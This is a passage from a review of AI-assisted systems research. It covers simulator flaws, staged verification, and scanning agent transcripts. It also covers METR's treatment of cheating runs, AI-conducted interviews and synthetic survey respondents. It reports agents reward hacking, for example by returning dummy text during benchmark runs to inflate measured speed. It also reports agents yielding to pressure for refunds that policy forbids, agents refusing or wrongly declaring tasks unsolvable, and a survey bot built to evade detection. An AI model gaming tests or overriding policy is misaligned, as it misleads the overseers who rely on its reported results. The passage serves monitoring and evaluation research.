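Engram, running with Claude Opus 4.6, turned this into a 456-line program that scored higher on the benchmark. The new program tries many orders and several placement rules. After each attempt, it goes through every pair of GPUs up to 25 times to check whether swapping two models would help, recalculating the pressure for each possible swap. A cluster of 10 GPUs has 45 pairs to check, and a cluster of 100 has 4,950, or 110 times as many.

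Even OpenEvolve's much shorter 66-line program scales worse than the original. Before placing a model on a GPU, it compares that GPU with all the others, which takes about M × G² steps for M models and G GPUs. For 50 models, that is 5,000 steps instead of 500 on 10 GPUs, and 500,000 instead of 5,000 on 100 GPUs.

The evaluator rewarded low memory pressure and successful placements, which do not depend on how long the program takes, so the loop did not penalize slow code. The slowdown matters if demand shifts every few seconds, because a slow program then leaves models in places that suited the previous demand. An operator who moves models once a day could probably accept it.

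Zhou and colleagues also argue, based on the code, that both programs can produce worse placements on other workloads. For example, OpenEvolve's program gives priority to large models, so it may place small, busy ones too late. The evidence is weaker for Engram's program, because the automated search found no weakness in the solution quality of any Engram program.

### Putting the check inside the loop

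Zhou and colleagues then tried to prevent the weaknesses using AdaEvolve with Claude Opus 4.6. In one version, they only described the four types of weakness in the prompt. In another, they ran AIChilles on every candidate, subtracted 100 points from the candidate's score if AIChilles found a weakness, and gave the model the input that had triggered it. The table shows how far the resulting programs beat the human-written ones, calculated from the reported scores.

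| Task | Original loop | Warning in prompt | AIChilles in loop |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Schedule database transactions | 50% | 17% | 4% |
| Place models on GPUs (Prism) | 20% | 11% | 0% |
| Balance load across experts | 12% | 9% | 21% |
| Reorder a table for a language model | 5% | 6% | 3% |
| Send data between clouds (Cloudcast) | None | None | None |

Even with the warning, the program for every task still had at least one weakness. With AIChilles in the loop, the final programs had none that AIChilles could find, but the two largest gains almost disappeared. The load balancer's score, however, went up. Each figure describes a single selected program, so some of these differences may be due to chance.

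The clean result for the final programs is weaker evidence than it looks, because AIChilles had become part of the evaluator and the loop had selected programs that passed it. An independent search, with a different method or more time, would be a better test. The penalty is also the same for every weakness, although an operator might accept a slower placement program for a 20% better score.

### Can a model tell when a simulator's flaw matters?

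AIChilles measures solution quality with the same evaluator that the search loop uses, so it can't find errors in the evaluator. A researcher could ask the research agent to look for such errors, but the agent would also have to judge whether they change which design is chosen.

Hwang, Cho and colleagues (2026) tested this judgement in *SIRIS*, using a simulator of the computers that run language models. They deliberately introduced seven different flaws into the simulator, one at a time, and built 29 pairs of problems. The two problems in a pair have the same flaw and the same four designs, and differ only in their workload. The same design comes first in both problems in the flawed simulator. According to the unaltered simulator, that design is best in one problem ("upheld") but not in the other ("overturned").

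In one pair, several GPUs share the work of answering requests. A GPU that has processed a long document can generate the answer itself or send its stored data to another GPU. All data leaving a GPU shares one network connection, but the flawed simulator gives each GPU a separate connection to every other GPU. The table shows the time, in seconds, within which 95% of requests finish for the two leading designs.

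| Workload and design | Flawed simulator | Unaltered simulator |
|---|---:|---:|
| Upheld: stay on the same GPU | 3.465 | 3.465 |
| Upheld: spread over other GPUs | 2.826 | 3.030 |
| Overturned: stay on the same GPU | 1.816 | 1.816 |
| Overturned: spread over other GPUs | 1.649 | 2.056 |

The flaw doesn't affect the design that sends nothing, but it makes spreading look better than it is in both problems. The error is large enough to reverse the ranking only in the overturned problem, because its documents are longer.

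The models could read the flawed simulator's code, settings and results, along with a correct description of the system, but couldn't run anything. They chose a design and then had one chance to review their choice. Let U be a model's accuracy on the upheld problems and O its accuracy on the overturned ones, both in percent. Hwang and colleagues define

judgement: J = (U + O) ÷ 2,

disposition: D = (U − O) ÷ 2.

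A model that always accepts the simulator's winner gets U = 100 and O = 0, so its judgement score (J) is 50 and its disposition score (D) is +50. A negative D means the model did better when it had to reject the winner. GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 had almost the same J, 66 and 67, but GPT-6 Sol was much more inclined to trust a wrong result, with a D of +29 compared with +10 for Grok 4.7.

Each of the 13 models made 87 attempts, three at every pair. GPT-6 Astra solved both problems in 79 of its attempts and GPT-6.1 Sol in 65, while every other model did so in fewer than half. With the unaltered simulator, nearly all the models were almost always right, so the difficulty was in dealing with the flaw.

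About a quarter of the responses that correctly named the flaw still chose the wrong design. Of these 319 responses, 190 kept a winning design that the flaw had invalidated, 102 rejected a winner that was still the best design, and 27 rejected an invalid winner but chose another wrong design.

Two responses to the upheld problem in the table show that the missing step was estimating how much time a flaw would add. GPT-6.1 Sol estimated that sharing the connection would raise the time for spreading to about 3.03 seconds, and kept the design because this was still below 3.465 seconds. Gemini 3.8 Flash found the same flaw but switched designs because of "severe contention", without making that estimate.

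Telling a model to check the simulator's code had mixed effects. With the instruction, GPT-5.6 Sol named the flaw in 166 of 174 responses, up from 112, and solved 25 more overturned problems, but it also got 16 more upheld ones wrong. The instruction may have hinted that something was wrong. In two smaller sets of trials, Hwang and colleagues asked models to check whether the flaw affected all designs equally, and the number of pairs solved rose from 61 to 74 out of 120. This seems an easy improvement to make, and it makes sense because only an error that affects designs unequally can change which one comes out ahead.

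The results cover only language model serving and one family of simulators. The correct answers also come from a simulator, so they may not hold on real hardware. Hwang and colleagues ran four scheduling policies on two real GPUs. Both versions of the simulator had picked the policy that gave the shortest waiting time on the GPUs, but the measurements were inconclusive about which policy processed the most text. The check included no case in which a model improved a real system by rejecting a simulator's result. The researchers also chose the problems so that the flaw matters in exactly half of them, which means the results can't be used to estimate how often real flaws matter.

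### From a cheap model to the real system

A research agent with a budget for real measurements can use them alongside reasoning to settle such questions. *Reality Is the Final Verifier* (Krentsel, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) recommends screening candidates in stages of increasing realism and cost, such as a mathematical model, a rough simulator, a detailed simulator, an emulator and finally the real system.

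Suppose a rough model takes one second per candidate, a simulator one minute and the real system one hour. Running 1,000 candidates on the real system would take almost six weeks. If only the best 100 from the rough model go to the simulator, and only the best five of those go to the real system, the whole process takes about seven hours.

The saving depends on the early stages keeping the best design, because later stages never test what earlier ones reject. Krentsel and colleagues therefore want researchers to calibrate each stage against the next, so that a design that passes an early test is likely to pass the more realistic one after it. It would also be sensible to send a few rejected designs on to the next stage to find out what the early test misses.

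Flynn tested a two-stage version on the genetic circuits. A rule that used 34% of the budget to re-score the faster simulator's top designs with the detailed model did better than the faster simulator alone in 330 of 360 comparisons. Compared with using the whole budget on the detailed model, the rule did better in 161 comparisons, tied in 37 and did worse in 162, although its average result was better. Flynn chose the 34% using the same data, so a new problem might need a different split.

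Measurements from later stages can also improve the earlier stages. In their database study, Cheng and colleagues used an outer loop to revise the simulator and an inner loop to search for better programs. They compared the simulator with measurements of several existing memory policies. A simulator that matches one policy may still be wrong about others, which matters because errors that differ between policies can change which one is chosen. They report that the resulting policy found data in memory 19.8% more often than the best existing method. However, an agent that is free to revise the simulator could also make its own candidates look better, so the real measurements have to stay outside its control.

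Chip designers face a harder version of this problem because making and testing a real chip is slow and expensive. *Computer Architecture's AlphaZero Moment* (2026) acknowledges that automated search may exploit errors in simulations of power, heat or workloads. It proposes measuring finished chips in use and correcting the models with those measurements. No such data would exist for the first generation of designs, so predictions for those designs would be the least reliable.

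### Deployment as the final test

Krentsel and colleagues argue that every test before deployment can fail in two ways. The written requirements may leave out something people want, and the model of the environment may leave out something that affects the result. In one example, an agent had to speed up a key-value store, a simple database that saves and retrieves values by name. The benchmark's values followed a predictable pattern, so the agent made the store about six times faster by having it regenerate values on request instead of storing them. The requirements didn't say that the store must keep whatever a user supplies, and the test data was unlike real data.

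Adding more agent reviewers doesn't remove these gaps if they work from the same requirements and the same model. A formal proof doesn't either, because it covers only the conditions someone wrote down. Krentsel and colleagues make an exception for narrow, closed problems. For example, a test can cover all 65,536 possible inputs to an adder for two 8-bit numbers. An open system faces new users, hardware and demand, so no earlier test can cover everything it will encounter.

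The paper concludes that only actual use can provide the final test, and that it should begin on a small scale. It recommends that a team first replay recorded traffic, then run the new program on a copy of live traffic without showing users the output. The team then gives the program to a small group of users, and finally to everyone, with monitoring and a way to go back. The paper bases this sequence on known failures and established engineering practice, and does not test it in an experiment.

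Krentsel and colleagues acknowledge that successful use does not prove a program correct. Use can reveal failures only under the conditions that occur. If a program fails on one request in 10,000, a trial with 1,000 requests has about a 10% chance of showing the failure, and reaching 95% takes roughly 30,000 requests. A differential test can find such a failure sooner because it searches for unfavourable inputs, but a trial can expose conditions that nobody thought to include in the test.

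## Analysing logs and agent transcripts by machine

A trial deployment exposes a failure only if the software records it and somebody finds the record. A busy service can write millions of log lines a day, and a single agent run can produce a million characters of text, so researchers often leave the first reading to a machine. System logs and agent transcripts need different methods. A system log consists mostly of short messages that programmers wrote in advance, in which the software fills in details such as times and addresses. A transcript contains free text and commands that a model produced during the run, and researchers often want to know whether the agent did the task in an acceptable way.

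### From log lines to a cause

Log analysis usually starts with parsing, which separates the fixed part of a message from the part that varies. For example, "worker 17 timed out after 3000 ms" and "worker 42 timed out after 3010 ms" come from the same line of code. If a program replaces the numbers with a placeholder, the two messages become identical, and the program can group and count them without a language model. AMD's *LogsLop* describes a small script that condenses repetitive lines this way. The script cut the error output of one PyTorch program to 48 lines, in which the real errors stood out.

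Counting log messages shows which are new or unusually common, but not what caused them. Suppose a disk fills up at nine o'clock, the database stops accepting data, and within a minute every web server reports timeouts. The timeouts outnumber the disk error by thousands to one, so an agent that ranks messages by frequency might blame the network. It should instead sort the message groups by time, compare them with a period when the service worked, and read the code that produced the earliest unusual message. Its diagnosis is still a hypothesis until someone frees some disk space and checks whether the timeouts stop.

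The comparison with a normal period is important because healthy software also logs warnings and errors. In The Eclectic Light Company's *Inside the Unified Log 7* (2025), a Mac developer asked Claude to diagnose a log extract and supplied a matching extract from another Mac with the same system version to make the task easier. The developer doubted that an AI given a normal log and a vague complaint about "problems starting the app" would report that nothing was wrong. One developer's trial isn't enough to settle this, but anyone can test it on their own system by including normal logs among the faulty ones.

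### Logging code written by agents

A log helps diagnose a problem only if the software recorded the relevant event. *Do AI Coding Agents Log Like Humans?* (Ouatiti, Sayagh and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier research on distributed systems in which many failures left no log entry. Coding agents now decide some of what gets recorded. The paper compares 4,550 pull requests (proposed sets of code changes) from agents with 3,276 from people in the same 81 open-source repositories.

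Agents added, changed or removed logging in 20.7% of their pull requests. In 58.4% of the repositories that had any logging changes, they did this less often than people did. Their messages were about as long as people's, and they handled errors similarly. The differences were mainly in routine logging, such as logging inside loops, which people did more in 32.5% of the repositories and agents did more in a smaller share. Routine messages record which steps finished normally, so leaving them out makes it harder to compare a failure with normal operation.

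Asking agents for better logging did not help much. Only 61 of the 1,308 agent pull requests with visible instructions had an instruction about logging. Ouatiti and colleagues report that agents failed to comply 67% of the time, but that figure matches only the 15 instructions from issue descriptions. When repository-wide instruction files are included, agents followed 8 of 49 requests to add or modify logging, or 16%. Some agents may never have received those files, so they did not necessarily ignore the instructions.

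People made 72.5% of the later changes to logging in the agents' pull requests. Ouatiti and colleagues describe these people as "silent janitors" who repair the agents' logging without mentioning it in code review. In human pull requests, though, people made 99.5% of the later changes. Among pull requests that introduced logging changes, later commits revised the logging slightly less often in agents' (77.2%) than in people's (81.6%). The study therefore shows that people still do most of the maintenance of logging, but it doesn't show that agents' logging needs more repair than people's.

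### Why a score needs the transcript behind it

Most agent benchmarks record only whether the final result passed. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) argues that such scores cannot be trusted unless someone also examines the logs, meaning the agent transcripts, to see how the agents got their results.

A score can misrepresent what an agent can do. It is too high if the agent copied a bug fix from the project's version history, and too low if the agent lacked a tool it needed. In one cybersecurity evaluation, installing missing Python packages raised performance by 10%. An agent that has the ability may also get stuck on pop-ups and CAPTCHAs on real websites. A score can also hide dangerous behaviour, because a coding agent gets zero whether it fails because of a typo or because it deleted a whole branch of the repository.

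Kirgis and colleagues demonstrate their approach on τ-Bench Airline, in which an agent handles customer service requests from a simulated passenger. The agent has to follow a written policy and can look up and change bookings in a database. They used pass^5, the probability that an agent succeeds in all five attempts at a task. This measure is strict, since an agent that succeeds 80% of the time has a pass^5 of 0.8⁵, or about 33%.

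Researchers looked for tasks that nearly every agent failed, had language models examine the failed runs, and then checked each task by hand. They concluded that 25 of the 50 tasks were flawed. Nine had answer keys that contradicted the airline's policy, eight had ambiguous instructions, and eight had database or grading errors. Excluding these tasks raised the average pass^5 of 13 models from 20.8% to 40.0%.

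Dropping tasks that almost all agents fail raises the average score whether or not the tasks are flawed, so the result depends on the defects being real. A separate review by researchers at Amazon is evidence that they are, since it flagged 20 of the same 25 tasks and only four others. But a careful reader could have found some of the defects without transcripts, such as an answer key that contradicts the policy. The case shows that transcripts are a good way to find defects, which is a weaker claim than the one in the paper's title.

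The transcripts also showed how agents responded to pressure. In 13 of the sound tasks, the simulated passenger pushed for something the policy forbids, such as an undeserved refund. GPT-4 Turbo and Gemini 2.5 Flash had similar pass^5 scores, but GPT-4 Turbo was about four times as likely to give in. That difference would matter to a company choosing between them, although real passengers may argue differently from simulated ones.

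### Objections to relying on transcripts

Kirgis and colleagues argue that benchmark designers cannot foresee every shortcut, in response to some critics who would rather fix the benchmarks. The audit by Shao and colleagues, described earlier, supports this argument.

Another objection is that results are what matter in the real world, so an agent that finds an unexpected shortcut has shown another kind of ability. Kirgis and colleagues answer that a benchmark is supposed to predict what an agent will do elsewhere, and an agent that passed by finding an answer file will not pass where there is no such file. This seems right for most benchmarks, but if a benchmark is meant to measure the ability to find any route to a result, the shortcut counts.

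The most serious objection is that nobody can read thousands of long transcripts, and the language models that researchers use as judges instead also make mistakes. Having a strong model read million-token transcripts several times is also expensive. Kirgis and colleagues reply that looking for one specific behaviour in a transcript is much easier than carrying out the task, and that reading a few runs closely is more informative than paying for additional ones. They do not compare the costs, and several of them work for organisations that make transcript analysis tools.

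Their own results for the judges are mixed. The table compares each review of the 50 airline tasks with their manual one.

| Reviewer | Tasks flagged | Flawed tasks found (of 25) | Sound tasks wrongly flagged (of 25) |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| GPT-5 | 35 | 23 | 12 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 33 | 24 | 9 |
| Amazon researchers | 24 | 20 | 4 |

The models missed very little, which makes them useful for deciding what people should read. But their raw counts are poor estimates of how many tasks are flawed. GPT-5 flagged 70% of the tasks when half were flawed. The manual review came after the automated one, so the models' output may have influenced it, and the real agreement between reviewers and models could be lower.

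### From a question to a scanner

How much a judge's errors matter depends on the question. A researcher who wants to know whether a coding agent ever deletes a database needs a judge that misses no cases, but can tolerate false alarms because a person can quickly dismiss them. To estimate how often something happens, the researcher needs to know how often the judge misses cases and how often it raises false alarms.

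*Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems* (Dubois, Zorer and colleagues, 2026) describes how to build and check a scanner. It uses Inspect Scout, an open-source tool that the UK government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) developed with Meridian Labs. Scout stores transcripts in a database, runs scanners on them and compares the results with human labels. Kirgis and colleagues used a similar tool called Docent, from the research organisation Transluce.

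In the worked example, models had done unexpectedly badly on Cybench, a set of 40 security exercises in which an agent has to find a hidden string of text. The main steps were:

1. **Question.** The researchers began by asking whether they could trust the evaluation. They read some low-scoring transcripts and found agents that called a step "too dangerous" or gave up halfway, so they narrowed the question to refusals.
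2. **Codebook.** They wrote a definition for each label (Dubois and colleagues call this a rubric). An agent could make no refusal, refuse partially but still make progress, avoid the task without saying so, or refuse throughout.
3. **Scanner.** A search for words such as "dangerous" and "sorry" missed many refusals, because models phrase them in different ways. The researchers therefore gave a language model the codebook and the whole transcript. In early trials it sometimes carried on with the security exercise instead of grading it, so they changed the prompt.
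4. **Human-labelled sample.** A researcher labelled 400 transcripts without using the scanner. Such a sample has to include transcripts that the scanner did not flag, or it can't reveal what the scanner missed.
5. **Error rates.** The researchers compared the scanner's labels with the human ones.

Dubois and colleagues also recommend having the scanner explain its reasoning before it gives a label and cite the relevant lines, which makes false claims easier to spot. For subjective judgements such as tone, they advise using several human raters, ideally without showing them the scanner's answers.

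The refusal scanner reached an F1 score of 0.998 for deciding whether a transcript contained a refusal. F1 combines precision, the share of flags that are correct, with recall, the share of real cases that the scanner flags:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall).

The score of 0.998 is close to perfect, but refusals are fairly easy to recognise, and a single researcher supplied the labels. After checking the results, the researchers expanded the definition of an indirect refusal to include agents that wrongly declare a task unsolvable. They then tested the new version on the same labelled transcripts, so this test was not independent. The paper also names GPT-5 as the scanner's model but gives the score for Claude Sonnet 4. As Dubois and colleagues point out, researchers have to validate a scanner again when they change its model.

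### Correcting the count

The labelled sample can also correct the scanner's count. Suppose a scanner looks for reward hacking in 1,000 transcripts and flags 80. Its sensitivity (another name for recall) is 0.80, so it flags 80% of the transcripts that contain a hack. Its specificity is 0.95, which means that it leaves 95% of the clean ones alone and wrongly flags the other 5%. If p is the true share of transcripts with a hack, then

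share flagged = sensitivity × p + (1 − specificity) × (1 − p).

Solving for p gives

p = (share flagged + specificity − 1) ÷ (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

= (0.08 + 0.95 − 1) ÷ (0.80 + 0.95 − 1) = 0.03 ÷ 0.75 = 0.04.

So about 40 transcripts contain a hack, half as many as the scanner flagged.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Contains a hack | 32 | 8 | 40 |
| Clean | 48 | 912 | 960 |
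| Total | 80 | 920 | 1,000 |

Only 32 of the scanner's 80 flags are correct. It correctly passes 95% of clean transcripts, but clean transcripts outnumber hacked ones 24 to 1, so the 5% it wrongly flags outnumber the hacks it catches. Epidemiologists correct for the same problem when they use an imperfect test to estimate how common a disease is.

For a rare behaviour, the corrected estimate depends heavily on the specificity. If the researcher measured specificity on 200 clean transcripts, the true value could plausibly lie between 0.92 and 0.98. The corrected estimate would be zero at 0.92, because false alarms alone would explain all 80 flags, and 77 at 0.98. An error in the sensitivity matters much less here, since raising it from 0.70 to 0.90 lowers the estimate only from 46 to 35.

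With only 80 flags, it is better for someone to read them all. They would find that 32 are real, and would then only need to estimate the number of missed hacks from a random sample of the other 920 transcripts. But a sample of 100 has about a 40% chance of including none of the eight missed hacks, which would make it look as if the scanner had missed nothing. Reading more transcripts lowers that chance.

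How the researcher picks the sample also affects the estimated error rates. Dubois and colleagues recommend sampling from every category of the scanner's output to ensure that rare cases are included. If the researcher labels the 80 flagged transcripts and 80 of the others, they would find 32 hacks in the first group and, on average, fewer than one in the second. The sensitivity calculated directly from these 160 transcripts would be about 98% and the specificity about 62%, instead of 80% and 95%. To get the right values, the researcher has to weight each unflagged transcript in the sample by 920 ÷ 80 = 11.5, the number of unflagged transcripts it represents.

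The scanner's error rates may also differ between the groups a study compares. Suppose two models each hack in 40 of 1,000 runs, but the second writes longer transcripts, on which the scanner's specificity is only 0.92. The scanner would flag 80 runs of the first model and about 109 of the second. Validating the scanner separately for each model would reveal the difference in specificity.

When a behaviour is common, misses tend to matter more than false alarms, so correcting for a model's errors can raise the count. In the audit of Frontier Science described earlier, the model that produced the 67% figure missed 9 of 38 real cases in the hand-labelled sample and wrongly flagged 2 of 15 clean runs. If that sample is typical, the correction raises the 67% to about 85%, though this is only a rough figure because the sample is so small.

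### Finding one bad command among hundreds

Unlike a refusal, which is often explicit, a hack can look like ordinary work. HackBench (Li and colleagues at Meta, October 2026) tests whether models can find the exact commands an agent used to cheat. It has 169 transcripts from machine learning research tasks, and the median transcript has 264 commands, of which one is a hack. In one hack, an agent that was supposed to speed up a language model returned dummy text whenever the benchmark ran, which raised the measured speed from 844 to 1,238 tokens per second.

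Natural hacks were too rare and too similar to fill the benchmark, so 128 of the transcripts contain artificial ones. GLM-5.2 inserted the hacking commands into real transcripts and edited the later outputs to match. Two other models checked the results, and people decided the cases where those two disagreed. The remaining 41 transcripts contain natural hacks that GPT-5.6 Sol had flagged and people had confirmed.

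The table gives the results for five of the eight models that Li and colleagues tested.

| Model | F1 | Recall | Precision |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Claude Opus 5 | 64.88 | 72.64 | 69.68 |
| Muse Wonder | 61.47 | 64.98 | 67.87 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 52.99 | 68.55 | 54.84 |
| Muse Spark 1.3 | 39.03 | 38.39 | 44.71 |
| GLM-5.2 | 32.33 | 32.96 | 37.40 |

The best model, Claude Opus 5, missed on average more than a quarter of the hacking commands in a transcript. Its F1 is lower than both its precision and its recall because Li and colleagues calculated F1 for each transcript and averaged the scores. GLM-5.2 came last, although it had written the artificial hacks.

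These scores may understate how useful the models would be to a human reviewer. If a transcript has one hacking command and a model returns that command plus one that isn't, its precision is 50%, its recall is 100% and its F1 is only 67%. But the reviewer would have to read only two commands instead of 264.

The natural hacks are all ones that a model had already found, so the benchmark contains no natural hack that GPT-5.6 Sol missed. The artificial hacks may also be easier or harder to spot than those an agent would produce during its own work.

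Every transcript in HackBench contains a hack, which is the benchmark's biggest limitation. The precision figures show how often a model picks the wrong command in a run that contains a hack, not how often it raises a false alarm on a clean run. Researchers therefore can't use these results to correct a count of hacked runs, because they don't include the specificity. If a monitor reads mostly clean transcripts, false alarms could easily make up most of its flags. One way to measure the false alarm rate would be to add the unedited versions of the artificial transcripts, once someone had checked that they were clean.

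### Three time horizons for one model

Even when researchers know which runs involved cheating, they have to decide how to count them. METR (2026) faced this problem in June when it tried to measure the 50% time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. This is the human working time of tasks that the model completes half the time. The model had a higher detected cheating rate than any other public model METR had tested with the same agent software.

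According to R&D World, METR calculated the figure in three ways:

| Treatment of cheating runs | 50% time horizon |
|---|---:|
| Count as failures (METR's usual rule) | About 11.3 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours |
| Count as successes | Over 270 hours |

A small example shows how the rule can have such a large effect. Suppose a model makes ten attempts at tasks that take a person a full day. It succeeds honestly in three, fails in four and cheats in three. Its success rate is 30% if cheating counts as failure, 60% if it counts as success, and 43% (three out of seven) if the researcher leaves those runs out. If cheating counts as success, the model succeeds more than half the time even on the longest tasks, so its time horizon has to be extrapolated beyond them. Transformer reports that METR's tasks take people between a few minutes and a day, so a figure above 270 hours is a very long extrapolation.

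Leaving out the cheating runs removed data from some of the most informative tasks. The confidence interval for the 71-hour estimate runs from 13 to 11,400 hours, and the upper end is more than five years of full-time work. An agent may also be more likely to cheat when it can't find an honest solution. If so, the remaining runs contain too large a share of successes, and the estimate is too high.

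METR didn't consider any of the three figures a robust measurement of the model's capabilities, but they give an idea of the possible range. The estimate is 11.3 hours if the model would have failed every task on which it cheated, and 270 hours if it would have completed them all honestly. The lower figure also depends on how well METR detected the cheating. Any cheating run that METR missed counts as an honest success and makes the figure too high, while any honest run wrongly classified as cheating makes it too low. The transcripts can't show what the model would have done without the shortcut. To find out, researchers would have to close the loopholes and run the tasks again.

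## Surveys, interviews and the labelling of data

Transcripts show what an agent did, but to find out what people think of a tool, researchers usually have to ask them. AI systems can help with most parts of a survey. Researchers have tested quite thoroughly how well these systems sort the answers, but have hardly tested how well they draft the questions.

### Drafting questions and finding participants

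Anthropic Interviewer is a tool in which Anthropic's Claude model interviews people by text chat. Researchers set the goals of a study, Claude drafts an interview guide, and the researchers revise and approve it. In *AI-Conducted Interviews in Empirical Software Engineering*, Gheyi, Albuquerque and colleagues (2026) also used AI to refine the instructions for their interviewer and then reviewed the result. Neither group compared its guide with one that people had written alone, so it is unclear whether using AI made the questions better or worse.

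In Anthropic's first study, the instructions to Claude included the researchers' hypotheses about each group of participants. This may help Claude ask about relevant subjects, but it can also bias the answers. For example, if the instructions mention that artists may fear for their jobs, Claude may bring up that fear before the artist does. Researchers can check the transcripts for this by seeing who raised each subject first.

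Finding participants is harder to automate. *An Investigation on How AI-Generated Responses Affect Software Engineering Surveys* (De Souza Santos, Santos and colleagues, 2025) explains that researchers can't draw a random sample of the world's software professionals because reliable figures on them rarely exist. Most studies rely on volunteers or people who are easy to reach. AI interviewers make much larger samples affordable, but a larger sample recruited the same way still leaves out people who are hard to reach or don't volunteer.

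### Anthropic's interviews with Claude

Anthropic (2025) published interviews with 1,250 professionals about their use of AI at work: 1,000 people from a wide range of occupations, 125 scientists and 125 people in creative jobs. The company recruited them through crowdworker platforms, where people take on small online tasks, but all the participants had another main job. Claude interviewed each person for 10 to 15 minutes, following an interview guide but adapting its questions to the answers. A researcher then analysed the transcripts with Claude's help, and a separate AI tool identified themes and counted how many participants mentioned each one.

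On a scale from 1 to 7, 97.6% of participants rated their satisfaction at 5 or higher, and almost as many felt that the conversation had captured their thoughts well. These ratings are good evidence that people accept AI interviews, but weaker evidence of the interviews' quality, because participants can't know what a better interviewer would have learned from them.

Anthropic also compared the answers with usage data. In the interviews, 65% of participants described AI's main role as helping them with tasks and 35% as doing tasks for them. In the company's records of Claude conversations, the split was 47% to 49%. People may see their work with AI as more collaborative than it is, but the figures come from different samples, and the interview figures are shares of people while the usage figures are shares of tasks. Someone who mostly works alongside the AI may still hand it many small jobs.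 For interviews after 23 March 2026, Anthropic's privacy notice allows the company to combine answers with aggregated data on the participants' own use of Claude, which would allow a fairer comparison.

The second study, Anthropic's *What 81,000 people want from AI*, was far larger. The company invited everyone with a Claude account to an interview during one week in December 2025. Claude interviewed 80,508 people from 159 countries in 70 languages, asking everyone the same main questions and choosing its own follow-ups. It then classified the answers, recording one main wish for AI and any number of concerns per person.

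Anthropic found that 67% of participants viewed AI positively. The sample was large enough that the random error in this figure is only about 0.2 percentage points, but the participants were active Claude users, who had already found AI useful enough to keep using it. If opinion in a population is evenly split but people with a positive view are twice as likely to end up in the sample, about 67% of the sample will be positive, whether it contains 800 people or 80,000.

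Claude asked about hopes before concerns, which may also have made the answers more positive. Anthropic acknowledges this but argues that question order can't explain everything, since hopes and fears went together much more strongly on some subjects than on others. This is a reasonable defence of the differences between subjects, but not of the overall level of optimism.

Follow-up questions also affected the results. Many participants talked about productivity at first and mentioned other wishes, such as more time with their families, only when Claude asked what they hoped to gain from being more productive. A good human interviewer would probably ask the same thing. Each person was counted under only one wish, so the share who mainly wanted "professional excellence" (18.8%) depends partly on how far the interviewer pressed them.

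Anthropic's *What 81,000 people told us about the economics of AI* (2026) uses the interviews to study jobs and productivity. It reports that productivity gains were largest in the best-paid and worst-paid occupations. These gains are based on people's own accounts, and software developers, at least, can misjudge how much AI speeds them up.

### Comparing AI and human interviewers

Neither Anthropic study included a comparison group interviewed by people. Gheyi and colleagues did not test whether AI and human interviews are equivalent either, but their study shows what such a test should check for.

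Researchers set up customised versions of ChatGPT to hold short voice interviews. They analysed 33 interviews about refactoring (restructuring code without changing what it does) and 33 about the use of AI in Scrum (a common way of organising software teams). All the participants lived in Brazil.

Of the 66 participants, 63 found the questions clear and 59 would take part again. Asked to compare AI and human interviewers, 25 leaned towards a human, 13 leaned towards the AI and 28 chose the midpoint. The most common complaints were generic questions (19 people), too little sensitivity to the answers (19) and a lack of depth (18). These complaints matter more for research than the high satisfaction, because a main reason to hold an interview instead of sending a questionnaire is the chance to follow up on answers. Only people who finished gave ratings, so the ratings probably leave out some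 of the least satisfied.

A bigger weakness is that the researchers did not collect the full conversations. Each participant asked ChatGPT for a structured summary and submitted that. Two summaries were about refactoring, although the participants' questionnaires named the Scrum study. The researchers could spot this mix-up because the subject was wrong, but they could not tell whether a summary had left out an objection or changed its emphasis. Full transcripts would solve this problem if participants agreed to share them.

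A proper comparison would randomly assign participants to an AI or a human interviewer, both using the same interview guide. Researchers would compare how many people dropped out, how many concrete examples each interview produced, and whether the two sets of interviews led to the same conclusions. Even if AI interviews were shallower, they could still be the better choice for a simple question, because a team could hold a thousand of them instead of twenty.

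### Synthetic respondents

Researchers create a synthetic respondent by describing a person, such as a junior developer at a bank, and asking a language model to reply as that person would. *Can AI Serve as a Substitute for Human Subjects in Software Engineering Research?* (Gerosa et al., 2023) discusses this idea for qualitative studies of software development. Gerosa and colleagues present the idea to invite debate, and state that they neither expect nor want AI to replace human subjects completely.

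To replace survey data, synthetic answers would have to match real ones in their averages, in how much they vary and in how they relate to one another. Matching the average is not enough. Suppose 50 junior and 50 senior developers rate a tool from 1 to 5, and a model then answers in their place:

| Source of the ratings | Juniors | Seniors | Everyone |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| People | 4.5 | 2.5 | 3.5 |
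| Model | 3.6 | 3.4 | 3.5 |

The overall average is exactly right, but the gap between the groups has shrunk from 2 points to 0.2. A company that relied on the model would not find out that its senior developers dislike the tool.

In *Synthetic Replacements for Human Survey Data?*, Bisbee, Clinton and colleagues (2024) had ChatGPT take on the roles of different people and answer questions from a large US election survey. The averages were close to the real ones, but the answers varied less, and the relations between variables often differed significantly from those in the real survey. Small changes to the prompt also changed the answers. The study used an older model and political questions, so its results may not hold for current models or for surveys of software developers.

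In *Guidelines for Empirical Studies in Software Engineering involving Large Language Models* (2025, last revised June 2026), Baltes, Angermeir and colleagues conclude that there is no compelling evidence that models can accurately simulate human participants. They also cite a warning that models tend to misrepresent demographic groups and make them look too uniform.

Generating more synthetic answers doesn't make them more representative of people. A researcher can produce 10,000 almost as easily as 100, which makes the statistical error look tiny, but the larger sample only gives a more precise estimate of how the model answers. Synthetic respondents seem more useful for testing a questionnaire before it goes to people. If a model's answer shows that a question can be misread, the researcher can reword it, and no finding depends on the model's answers.

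### Automated answers in online panels

Sometimes a model answers a survey without the researcher's knowledge. Many studies recruit participants from online panels, whose members are paid to answer surveys. Sean Westwood, a political scientist at Dartmouth College, built an AI agent that could complete these surveys. The Association for Psychological Science's *The Biggest Threat to Online Data Collection Is Humans, Not Bots* reports that the agent's answers were indistinguishable from a person's and that it evaded detection. Westwood concludes in the abstract of his 2025 paper, reproduced in DC Sociological Society's *An AI threat to online survey research?* (2025), that researchers can no longer assume that a coherent response comes from a human.

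Checking survey answers is no longer enough to establish that people wrote them. Researchers also need evidence about who is answering, for example from a panel that verifies its members or an employer that invites its own staff. Even this doesn't rule out automated answers, because a verified member can still hand the survey to an AI agent.

A small number of automated answers can distort a survey on something rare. Suppose 10% of developers have caused a security incident, but 5% of the responses come from agents that always answer "yes". The survey will show 0.95 × 10% + 5% = 14.5%, which is 45% higher than the true figure.

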